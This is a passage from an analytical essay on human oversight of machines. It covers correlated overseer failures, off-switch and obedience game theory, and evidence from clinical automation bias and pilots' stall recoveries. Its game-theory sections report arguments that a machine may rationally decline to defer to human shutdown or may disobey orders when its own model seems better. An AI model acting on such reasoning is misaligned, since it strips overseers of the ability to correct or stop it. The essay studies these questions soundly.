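Suppose a machine proposes 10,000 actions, 9,000 on familiar ground and 1,000 on unfamiliar ground, with the values of p and d from the first two cases. It proposes 90 harmful actions on familiar ground and 200 on unfamiliar ground. The overseer misses 18 of the 90 and 120 of the 200, or 138 in total.

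An auditor who tested this overseer by planting errors at random would place 90% of them in familiar situations and find that the overseer caught 76% overall. The auditor would then expect about 70 of the 290 harmful actions to get through, half the real number. The overseer catches only 52% of the machine's own errors because most of them occur in unfamiliar situations, where the overseer is weakest.

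Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first system's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and here the ratio is about 2. It can't be calculated for a situation nobody has met before, because there is no record to calculate it from.

This doesn't require the machine to influence the overseer. If the machine does influence the overseer, the hit rate in unfamiliar territory may fall further. A drop of only 10 percentage points, from 40% to 30%, would make the weakened overseer's vetoes no better than random.

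Most direct evidence of shared failure comes from software written by people. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A collection of technical notes on driverless cars, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), similarly reports that using different programs as backups for each other can help a lot, but usually much less than it would if their failures were independent. These programs did the same job, so a machine and a human overseer could share fewer failures.

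It could even be negative. Ghanem also cites work by Littlewood and Miller showing that two checks with very different methods can, in principle, outperform independent ones, because each is strong where the other is weak. The dermatologist who recognises pen marks on a patient's skin is a check of this kind.

Scoring the person and the machine separately is therefore a poor way to measure how safe they are together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. The share of hazards that both miss could be from 0% to 20%.

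### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same calculation to study whether a robot would have a reason to leave its own off switch working. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off.

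If the robot waits, a rational person who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse on average than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anywhere between −40 and 60, with all values equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, which makes the booking worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she says no, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, 8 more than booking at once.

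If Rob instead thinks the value is between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Asking adds only 0.5 because Rob is already 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel.

These gains assume that Alice never makes a mistake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop this assumption in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* and show that the value of asking depends on five quantities: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, how reliably the person judges good actions, and how reliably the person judges bad ones. Subtracting the value of acting at once from the value of asking gives the formula for V with c = 0, where H − B is the average loss avoided and G is the average gain given up.

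Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the hotel is a good choice. In the first version, the gain from asking is 8 − 26e, which falls to zero when she is wrong about 31% of the time. In the second, it is 0.5 − 41e, which falls to zero when she is wrong about 1.2% of the time. A noisy line that reversed the same share of her answers would have the same effect. Neth uses this possibility to argue that a machine might not defer even to a perfectly rational person.

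Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an overseer who errs badly to a toddler alone in a self-driving car on the way to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is unlikely to understand what is wrong with its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, they express the gain from deferring as

σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

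Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's estimate of U. E[π′] is how quickly, on average, the person becomes more likely to approve the action as its value rises. Pr(C) is the chance that the person reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's answers being related to U, and the second is what the robot would lose if something random, such as lightning, pressed the switch. This resembles the split above between random stopping and judgement. Again, the person must do better than chance for the veto to help.

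The game is less reassuring when both sides are in unfamiliar territory. One problem is that the robot uses its own beliefs to calculate the gain from deferring. If it is sure of U, deferring is optimal only if the person makes no mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that a machine dealing with an imperfectly rational person will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. But models can be very confident in situations unlike their training, so a machine may calculate no gain from deferring when it most needs to defer.

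Another problem is that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their game, the chance that the person lets the action go ahead is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less rational person. With β at 10, this person would let through 38% of actions worth −5 but fewer than 1% of those worth −50. The assumption seems reasonable for someone choosing a hotel, but firefighters who don't know that a building's heat shielding is damaged won't judge the building's safety any better just because their lives depend on it.

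Most importantly, the person in the game knows what the action is worth. Doctors in April 2020 knew they wanted their patients to survive, but didn't know whether early ventilation would help. The game shows why a machine that is unsure what people want should ask them. But if the machine is unsure what its action will do, the person may not know either.

### Whether a machine should obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders instead of a yes or no. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot can either follow every order or use all the orders so far to work out what the person wants and then do that.

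If the robot's model of the person is correct, the second approach is at least as good on average, and better unless the person is perfectly rational. The robot gains more in the long run from disobeying people who make more mistakes, though it takes longer to learn what they want. This supports the case for binding people to the robot's decision, but only if its model is correct.

Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out features of the world that the person cared about. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones. A robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter is missing a feature when it finds a vase there, so the argument for disobedience is weakest in unfamiliar territory.

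They also suggest a way for the robot to detect the problem. With one common method of learning from orders, a robot with a correct model should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. The robot can therefore obey for a while and check how often its model would have led it to disobey a first order. If this happens often, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the check improved the robot's performance when its model was missing features and made it no worse when the model wasn't. But a check at the start wouldn't catch a feature that begins to matter later, as when a new disease arrives.

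Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience until then. They assume a person who can make mistakes but knows what they want, so this advice has less support if the person doesn't understand the situation.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

An overseer may not need to understand much. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, simulated an agent crossing a grid where lava had appeared since its training. At each step, the agent chose whether to act or ask, and the overseer chose whether to trust it or step in. The overseer didn't know where the agent was going. It could step in only if the agent asked, and it did so by picking a random move that avoided the lava. The two still learned to get the agent to its goal without touching the lava. This supports the idea that recognising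 danger can be enough, but the simulation made that easy because the overseer could always recognise lava.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a person and a machine that see different parts of a situation. They prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone with no loss, even if neither knows the full situation. So when the situation is new to both, the veto's value depends on whether the overseer knows anything the machine doesn't. An overseer who sees only the machine's account adds nothing in this model. But the model assumes that both sides reason perfectly and want the same outcome, and a real overseer might still catch a mistake in the machine's reasoning.

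When the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't, the AI's request for approval can itself give the human information. In one example from Garber and colleagues, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and an AI assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, and old code fails on the new system, for a payoff of −1. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one.

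If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving only on the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. The assistant then skips the question when a mistake would do little harm, and the user can infer from a question that the code is new.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) develops this idea for machines that know about a danger their overseer can't see. In one example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and the load will probably fall. The operator can't see this, and the robot doesn't know how much the operator cares about safety compared with speed.

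For this operator, the grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and the operator would let the robot go ahead. Asking for approval won't change this if the operator treats the request as routine, and it lowers the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask and the load probably falls. Tong uses the term "slab" of avoidable harm for the range of cases like this, where harm happens even though the robot has information about the danger and the operator has the power to stop it.

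The solution is for the robot to ask only when it has found a hazard, and for the operator to know this. The operator can then infer from a request that the shelf is unsafe. Averaged over cases with and without a hazard, this arrangement is worth 96 more than always going ahead, even if the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that the operator would want to stop. Without it, the operator could learn that the robot's fast grabs are risky only by watching loads fall.

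When a situation is new to both the operator and the robot, the robot may not know about the danger either, and then it has nothing to signal. It could ask for approval whenever something looks strange, but its requests would become less informative, and if it asked every time, they would give the operator no information. In Tong's example, the operator should stop the robot if the chance of a hazard is above 34%. If the operator initially thinks the chance is 5%, then by Bayes' rule, a request should change the operator's decision only if the robot is almost ten times as likely to ask when there is a hazard as when there isn't.

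### The quantities in dispute

The three views of what should happen in unfamiliar territory rest on different guesses about the quantities in the formula. People who want to keep the veto expect d to stay well above f. People who want to make the machine's decision binding expect d and f to be close together and G to be high, so that needless vetoes cause most of the harm. Supporters of an automatic stop also doubt that overseers can tell good actions from bad ones, but they expect the fallback to cause little loss.

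We therefore need evidence on three questions. The first is whether overseers notice the machine's errors, which limits how high d can be. The second is whether they act well once they notice, because a veto that comes too late prevents nothing, and a badly handled takeover raises both B and G. The third is how much harm the fallback causes compared with letting the machine continue.

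## Do overseers notice when the machine is wrong? Evidence from medicine

Doctors can reject many of a machine's wrong answers and still not realise that the machine has stopped working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 people an AI that judged heart sounds, and made the AI worse as the experiment went on. The researchers call all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors.

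Each participant heard 40 recordings through headphones, with pictures of the sound on a screen, and classified each one as normal or abnormal. The AI gave a verdict on every recording. Participants had read that it was 96% accurate. It got 9 of the first 10 recordings right, then 6 of the next 10, 5 of the 10 after that, and none of the last 10. For those last 10, the pictures also came from a different recording than the sound, which the researchers intended as an extra sign of a serious fault.

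Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%).

In the last block, every AI verdict was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they rejected the verdict. Their 58% accuracy is therefore also the hit rate for that block. The first block allows a rough estimate of the false-veto rate. The AI was wrong on one of the ten recordings there, and participants' 81% accuracy means they rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct verdicts, depending on how often they rejected the wrong one. If the two blocks are comparable, participants were three to six times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one.

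Participants clearly had some ability to tell the AI's good verdicts from its bad ones, but they might have done better by always accepting its verdicts or by working without it. Always accepting them would have given 90% accuracy in the first block. In the other three blocks, participants were less accurate than people working without the AI, judging by the half of the group whose unaided answers the researchers recorded.

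Some of the conditions made the task easier for participants. The heart sounds were equally difficult in all four blocks, so only the machine was failing, and participants could replay a recording as often as they liked. The test was also artificial in some ways. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, and few real systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness might explain some of the decline, although unaided accuracy held steady.

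### Bad advice and people trained to question it

Teaching doctors about AI errors doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

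Three other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with correct advice averaged 84.9% and the group with faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

Only half of the cases contained errors, so the gap in those cases was probably about twice as large, or 28 points. But the trial compared faulty advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. Correct advice from ChatGPT may have helped the other group and so explain some of the gap, which means we can't tell whether physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone.

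*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a study that did include a condition without AI. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. Depending on the condition, they saw an AI's prediction of the percentage chance of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither. Good performance meant rating concern high for patients who went on to have an emergency and low for the rest.

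Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of more than 100% presumably means that they were more worried about the stable patients than about those in danger, which fits the researchers' remark that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy without it. When the nurses saw a wrong prediction for one of these cases, they tended to make the same mistake. If Morey and colleagues had only tested the nurses and the algorithm separately, they would have seen complementary strengths and might have expected the nurses to catch the algorithm's mistakes. The earlier example of an overseer who misses 30% of harmful actions assumed that the overseer's errors were independent of the machine's, but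 here, showing nurses the predictions made their errors depend on the algorithm's.

The highlighted data barely helped, even when it didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar that "swept everything else away", Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The research paper, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), proposes that evaluators of such systems test people and AI together, on cases where the AI performs well, moderately well and badly.

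Clinicians have done better at catching errors by some older machines. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians rejected the wrong label in about three quarters of cases, perhaps because a doctor can check it against the trace. They accepted it in the rest, and 10% of all cases led to unnecessary drugs.

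Some evidence from practice also suggests that doctors don't simply copy what an AI tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot with those of doctors whose patients hadn't. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance. If doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have looked different. But the comparison doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

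### Noticing a conflict and giving way

An overseer who lets an error through may have failed to notice it, or may have noticed it and deferred to the machine anyway. We can partly separate these two explanations in the heart-sound experiment, because half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

This group's unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, but in the last block they were right only 52% of the time after seeing the AI's answers. The AI was always wrong in that block, so anyone who had first answered correctly then saw an answer that contradicted their own. Those who switched had noticed the conflict and chosen the AI's answer.

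Their confidence ratings suggest how this happened. Participants became less sure of their own first answers, although these were as accurate as before, and their trust in the AI fell more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Repeated disagreements are evidence that either the participant or the AI is getting worse, and a participant who believes the 96% figure will reasonably conclude that it isn't the AI.

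The nurses seem to have failed at an earlier point. Morey and colleagues think they didn't reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and that they were neither lazy nor deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. The prediction seems to have changed how they saw the patient, by giving them what data-frame theory calls a frame, and they interpreted the vital signs to fit it.

These two failures call for different remedies. Someone who doesn't notice a conflict needs a source of information that the machine's answer hasn't influenced. Someone who notices but gives way already has the information and needs a reason to act on it. The law may discourage doctors from doing so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who thinks the AI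 is probably wrong may therefore still find it personally safer to go along with it.

A bare veto, which lets people reject the AI's answer without giving their own, might help those who notice a conflict but doubt themselves. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had to choose between "normal" and "abnormal", so rejecting the AI's verdict meant backing their own. They couldn't refer the recording to a cardiologist instead. Someone with that option would only need to believe that the disagreement was worth a second look. None of these experiments tested this option, which also requires an available cardiologist.

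### Forming a view first, and other remedies

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a popular remedy for automation bias. It should make them look properly at the case and give them something to compare with the AI's answer. It didn't improve accuracy overall in a study by Schlicker and colleagues, who had expected it to help. In the last block, participants who saw the AI's verdict first got 65% right, against 52% for those who answered first. There were only 24 people in each group, so this is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm, but it is a reason not to rely on the remedy.

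By contrast, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which clinicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. The results may differ because the heart-sound AI gave one-word verdicts without explanation. Perhaps forming their own view first protects doctors more against a persuasive argument than against a bare verdict. Doing so may also be worth the extra time because it keeps them in practice.

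Another idea is to give doctors signals about when to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a randomised trial of this approach, planned for 50 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1. The nudge combines a reminder of the AI's general accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for the particular case. The trial was still recruiting in March 2026.

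*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, the usual practice, didn't improve their decisions. Their decisions did improve when they were shown how the AI had done in earlier cases similar to the current one, especially cases where it had been confident but wrong. Participants didn't report understanding the system any better, and Wang concludes that people learn how far to rely on an AI more from seeing its record than from explanations.

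In a new situation, however, the display has no similar earlier cases to report. The AI's confidence is also least trustworthy there, so showing a green light could be worse than showing no light. It might be most useful for the display to show that there are no comparable cases on record. To do that, the system would have to recognise the case as unfamiliar, which would take the same detector as an automatic stop.

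### Skill after a period with AI

Bainbridge's worry that operators lose skills they no longer use now has some support from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can point out likely ones on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several centres compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI, before and after AI became part of their routine. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the doctors found adenomas less often in the later period.

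The study was observational and compared two periods, so it can't rule out that something else changed between them, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. According to the review, the evidence that reliance on AI can impair performance is limited and doesn't establish how common, large or lasting the harm is in routine practice. AI assistance also raised detection in colonoscopy while it was in use, so patients may be better off on balance. The lost skill would matter mainly when the AI is unavailable, or when it is wrong and a doctor needs to veto it.

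The skill of listening to hearts and lungs may be particularly vulnerable because it depends on a trained ear. *Chest auscultation*, an article on AI-assisted stethoscopes, points out that clinicians were getting worse at it before these devices existed. The new risk is that some will never learn it. But the article also describes how clinicians who already have the skill might improve by comparing what they hear with what the machine reports. Whether AI improves or weakens an overseer's judgement may therefore depend on whether they had the skill before they began using it. Hospitals that introduce these tools could be reassured by the effect on current staff and overlook the effect on trainees.

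### Cases unlike the machine's training

In nearly all of these experiments, the machine was wrong about cases that were familiar to the people. An early attempt to test people and AI on unfamiliar cases, from outside medicine, is Liu, Lai and Tan's *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021). They argued that earlier studies had favored the AI by testing it on cases much like its training data, and they expected people to contribute more when the cases were different.

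They created unfamiliar cases by leaving a group out of the training data. In two tasks, which used records of American defendants, the AI learned only from people aged at least 25 or 26 and then also had to make predictions about younger ones. In the third, it learned to guess a person's profession from longer online biographies and was then also tested on short ones. Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online, who judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases each. Some worked alone, and this is how their accuracy compared with the AI's:

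| Task | People, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, familiar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Breaking the terms of pretrial release** | 60.9% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| **Reoffending within two years** | 60.0% | 54.5% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| **Profession** | 63.5% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |

"Familiar" here means familiar to the AI. The participants had not spent years judging older defendants, but they also did worse on the younger ones. Young defendants may be harder to predict. Whatever the reason, the AI and the people both did worse on the same group, which makes a shared failure more likely.

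In the two crime tasks, the AI's accuracy fell by 13 and 9 points, while people's fell by 5 or 6. This supports the earlier point that a veto can become more valuable in unfamiliar situations even though the overseer gets worse. But when people caught up with the AI in these tasks, neither did much better than random guessing, which would have been right 50% of the time.

On unfamiliar cases, people who had the AI's help did about as well as the AI alone in the crime tasks and were still clearly behind it in the profession task. They were less likely to accept a wrong prediction about a young defendant than about an older one, which suggests they could spot the AI's mistakes. However, they also agreed with the AI less often about young defendants in general, so some of this may have been indiscriminate doubt. The participants were not judges, and the AI was simple even for its time, so the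 exact figures are weak evidence about professionals working with current systems.

A more recent experiment with physicians comes closer to a situation that is new to everyone. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, invented a treatment so that no participant could have experience of it. An AI incorrectly sorted patients into a more sensitive group and a less sensitive group. The physicians decided which patients should get the treatment, and had information that contradicted the AI.

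In one version the treatment worked moderately well, and equally so in both groups of patients. In another it didn't work at all. The physicians trusted the AI's classification in both versions, and in the second they didn't realise the treatment was useless.

This counts against the view that people should keep the veto because noticing a problem is easier than solving it. Without past experience, the physicians could only notice the problem by learning from results, and the AI's labels seem to have interfered with that learning. The fire officer in the burning house had a firm expectation of what water does to a fire, whereas the physicians' only expectation about the new treatment came from the AI.

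### COVID-19 at the bedside and in the committee

People did notice a problem with the sepsis alerts at Michigan, and the hospital-wide figures help to explain why. In each of the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9% or 10% of patients across the 24 hospitals studied by Wong and colleagues set off an alert on a given day. The figure rose to 11% one week after the first case, then to 15% and 21%, before settling at 23%. Someone with a weekly count could have seen by the second week that something had changed, without knowing anything about the virus. The nurses had no such count, but they were receiving the alerts.

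A nurse could ignore an alert, but only the hospital's committee for clinical AI could switch off the model for the whole hospital. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends a similar division of labour more generally. Bedside staff should report when a model's predictions clash with their judgement, or when their patients or ways of working have changed. The committee should monitor the model's performance and decide whether to retrain it or turn it off. It should also make reporting easy and tell staff what came of their reports.

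So the useful veto at Michigan came from both the nurses, who noticed the problem, and the committee, which stopped the alerts. There is little sign that the committee had better data than the nurses. Wong and colleagues published their count more than a year later, and they write that the hospital acted after reports from nurses. But the committee certainly had the authority to act on many people's complaints at once. Combining complaints also deals with the self-doubt seen in the heart-sound experiment, because one person who disagrees with a machine may wonder who is wrong, while complaints from nurses across a hospital are harder to explain away.

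Nurses' impressions can also contain information that a program lacks. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four hospital units to rate on a five-point scale how likely each patient was to deteriorate, and found that their worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. A hospital could collect such ratings routinely and look for days when the nurses' worry and the model's scores diverge. But these were ordinary patients, and nurses' worry about patients with a new disease might be less predictive, or might be high for all of them.

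Staff at the bedside were much less likely to notice what the sepsis model missed. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a University of Michigan study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and rarely found one that staff hadn't already spotted. It was performing poorly long before COVID-19, but nurses have nothing to report when an alert never appears, so detecting that kind of failure takes someone with records of thousands of patients.

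If the model was no better in April 2020 than it had been before, few of the silenced alerts would have told staff about a sepsis case they didn't already suspect. Falling back on ordinary care without alerts therefore probably did patients little harm, which made the decision to stop easier to get right than it may have seemed at the time.

Doctors had no comparable way to check their own treatment decisions early in the COVID-19 pandemic, such as the disputed choice to put patients on ventilators early. A doctor who did so saw some patients die and others recover, but would also have seen both outcomes after waiting longer. The doctor could not know what would have happened to a given patient under the other approach. Researchers had to compare the outcomes of many patients to learn which approach worked better.

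Within the same few weeks, hospital staff quickly noticed that a program was misbehaving but couldn't tell whether early ventilation, one of their most drastic treatments, was helping. The nurses could compare the alerts with those of an ordinary shift, but nobody yet knew the normal course of COVID-19. If the program had recommended early ventilation, its overseers would have had no better basis for a veto than they had for judging their own use of it. A committee with time and records could eventually have found out whether the treatment helped, but only after many patients had received it.

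The hospital took more than three weeks after the first COVID-19 admission to pause even the alerts. This delay was tolerable because the model only gave advice, which nurses could ignore in the meantime. When a machine acts on its own, the person watching it may have only seconds to notice a problem and respond.

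## Do people intervene well when surprised? Evidence from aircraft upsets

Pilots usually notice within seconds that an aircraft is doing something they didn't expect, but they respond much less reliably. Much of the evidence comes from upsets, in which an aircraft unintentionally pitches, banks or changes speed far beyond the normal range of airline flying.

One common kind of upset is a stall, in which the wing loses lift and the aircraft starts to fall. This happens when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes so steep that air no longer flows smoothly over the wing. An aircraft can stall at any speed, even with its nose pointing down and its engines working normally.

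To recover from a stall, the pilot has to push the nose down, which reduces the angle at which the wing meets the air. This goes against instinct, because the aircraft is already falling and the ground may be close. *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2014) sets out the procedure that the major aircraft makers agreed on. The pilot disconnects the automation and holds the nose down until the stall warning stops, and only then levels the wings and adds power as needed. Many airline pilots had practised an older procedure for years, which relied on engine power to get out of the stall while losing as little height as possible.

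### Startle and surprise

Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. According to *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), startle typically begins within a tenth of a second, with a blink and a flinch, and turns into a stress response if the threat continues. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they observe. It can happen without startle, for example when a display quietly goes blank. In terms of the data-frame theory, a surprised pilot may have to replace the frame they use to understand the flight, and stress can make this harder.

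Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight short simulator scenarios, including a lightning strike, a false stall warning and a piece of cargo breaking loose. While flying, the pilots heard a series of numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. They answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. Surprise had no significant effect of its own.

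A delay of 49 milliseconds hardly matters in most emergencies, and the button task doesn't show whether pilots made good decisions about the aircraft. Some of the surprises may also have been too easy to resolve, since a pilot whose main display went black could look at the backup display or out of the window. Dealing with a problem by hand seemed to slow pilots more than startle did. They answered about 257 milliseconds more slowly after an engine failure than during a normal take-off, even after the researchers adjusted for startle and surprise.

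A wrong expectation can also cause a wrong action without any shock. *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (Landman, 2019) describes two experiments, one in a simulator and one in a real aircraft, that misled participants about which way they were banking. When they had to level the wings, some misread the horizon display and moved the controls the wrong way, too quickly for panic to explain it. A calm overseer can therefore intervene wrongly too, because a wrong expectation affects how they read the evidence.

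### The same stall, expected and unexpected

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots the same simulated stall twice, once with advance notice and once without. All the pilots had just been briefed on the recovery procedure and had practised eight upsets, four of them stalls.

To make the other stall unexpected, the researchers told the pilots that they were starting a new part of the session, about illusions of motion. They then asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale posted beside the throttles. While the pilots were looking at it, a sudden tailwind took 75 knots off the aircraft's airspeed in five seconds. Half the pilots had the unexpected stall first and half had it second. This is how many of the 20 followed each part of the procedure:

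| | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| **Disconnected the automatic throttle early** | 11 | 6 |
| **Began by pushing the nose down** | 16 | 6 |
| **Pushed down far enough and at the right times** | 10 | 5 |
| **Used the trim to help hold the nose down** | 9 | 3 |

No pilot followed more of the procedure when the stall was unexpected than when they expected it. The average time before the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although part of that delay probably came from pilots looking away from the instruments. The count in the second row is strict because it excludes pilots who pushed the nose down but made a strong rolling or rudder movement at about the same time.

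But all 20 pilots recovered from both stalls. They lost an average of about 1,700 feet in the unexpected stall and 1,500 in the expected one, and none came near a critical safety limit. They reported much more surprise in the unexpected stall but not significantly more anxiety, so their performance seems to have worsened without much extra fear. They would probably have been more afraid in a real emergency.

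Schroeder and colleagues had earlier surprised 45 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. They briefed the pilots on the new stall procedure, then had them fly an approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington, supposedly to get used to the simulator. At about 1,950 feet, a 74-knot tailwind built up over five seconds and stalled the aircraft.

All 45 pilots recovered, but only 10 followed the whole procedure correctly, and only 19 held the nose down until the warning stopped. One pilot kept saying "get the nose down" while failing to do it, banked to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet. He said afterwards that he had known what to do but could not make himself do it.

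This study doesn't show how much of the pilots' trouble came from surprise, because it had no matching stall that they expected. Some may have used the older procedure out of habit. After the surprise stall, the pilots practised announced stalls with an instructor, and the average pilot then performed well when tested. They could learn the procedure, but hearing it in a briefing was not enough for most of them to use it in an emergency.

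*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) with 18 active Boeing 747 pilots. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented the way pilots practise them. When the same emergencies then came up in ways they hadn't seen in training, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven's explanation is that pilots in standard drills already know what is coming, so they don't practise recognising the emergency.

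In all three studies, the event was unexpected but not entirely new. Pilots learn about stalls at the start of their training, and those in the studies had either just heard the correct response or practised it for years. In a situation new to everyone, there may be no correct response to remember. The studies may therefore understate how badly people intervene in unfamiliar situations.

However, in the two studies that report whether pilots recovered from surprise stalls, all 65 did. Pilots can follow a procedure imperfectly without losing the aircraft. But if the 65 are treated as one sample, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4.5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which would be far too high for an airline.

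### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals apparently blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings stopped agreeing, so the autopilot disconnected. The final report by BEA, France's air-accident investigation bureau, describes what the crew did next.

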